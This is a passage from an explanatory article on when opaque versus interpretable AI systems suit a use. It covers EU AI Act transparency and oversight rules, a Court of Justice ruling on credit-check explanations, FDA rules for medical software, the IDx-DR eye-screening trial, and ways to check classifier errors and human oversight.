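- Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks.
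- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

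Article 86 covers most of the uses the Act lists by name, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

Under the Act as adopted, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Anyone who has to comply can find the current dates in the latest consolidated text.

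European data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. That suggestion is close to Besold and Uckelman's second condition. The ruling also means that publishing a model does not by itself satisfy the duty to explain.

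US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Makers can still sell opaque software, but they generally have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that asked makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The phrase "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody can state.

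The FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows that it may accept evidence of accuracy in place of a full explanation. The program detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor's interpretation. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It looks for recognised signs of disease, so it is not completely opaque, but the trial measured only whether its answers were right. In a 2025 review of the debate over explainable medical AI, Blackman found the arguments against autonomous opaque algorithms compelling, but not those against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Under that distinction, a program that replaces a doctor's judgement needs a stronger case than one that informs it.

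### What the choice turns on

These arguments lead to different conclusions in different fields because they depend on how serious an error would be, whether people can check outcomes, whether anyone is owed an explanation, and whether there is a competitive model that people can understand.

| Use | Cost of an error | Can people check outcomes? | Are reasons owed? | Is there a readable rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
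| Analysing a chess game | Very low | Fully, in small endgames | No | None of equal strength |
| Screening photographs for eye disease | Possible loss of sight | Yes, by expert examination | Yes, to patient and doctor | Hard to build from pixels |
| Deciding on loans | High for the applicant | Only for approved loans | Yes | Often |
| Sending pneumonia patients home | Possible death | Only under existing treatment | Yes, to patient and doctor | Yes |

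According to the table, an opaque program is the better choice for chess and a readable one is better for pneumonia. For eye disease, a good trial can justify using a program that nobody fully understands, because experts can examine the same eyes and check whether the program was right.

Wrongful refusals by a loan classifier are hard to detect because the lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. If the classifier wrongly refuses everyone from one town, there will be no loans there to reveal the mistake. The lender could measure the error by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay, though this costs money. With a readable model, staff could see the rule about the town at once, provided the model uses the town itself and not another attribute that stands in for it.

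When an organisation owes people reasons for a decision and no readable model is accurate enough, it can have a person decide, treating the classifier's output as one piece of evidence. Woods favoured this arrangement over asking people to accept or reject a finished answer. It works only if the person has time to examine the case and has other evidence to weigh. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An organisation can test its arrangement by slipping in a few cases where the right answer is known and the classifier's advice is wrong, then counting how often staff disagree with the advice.
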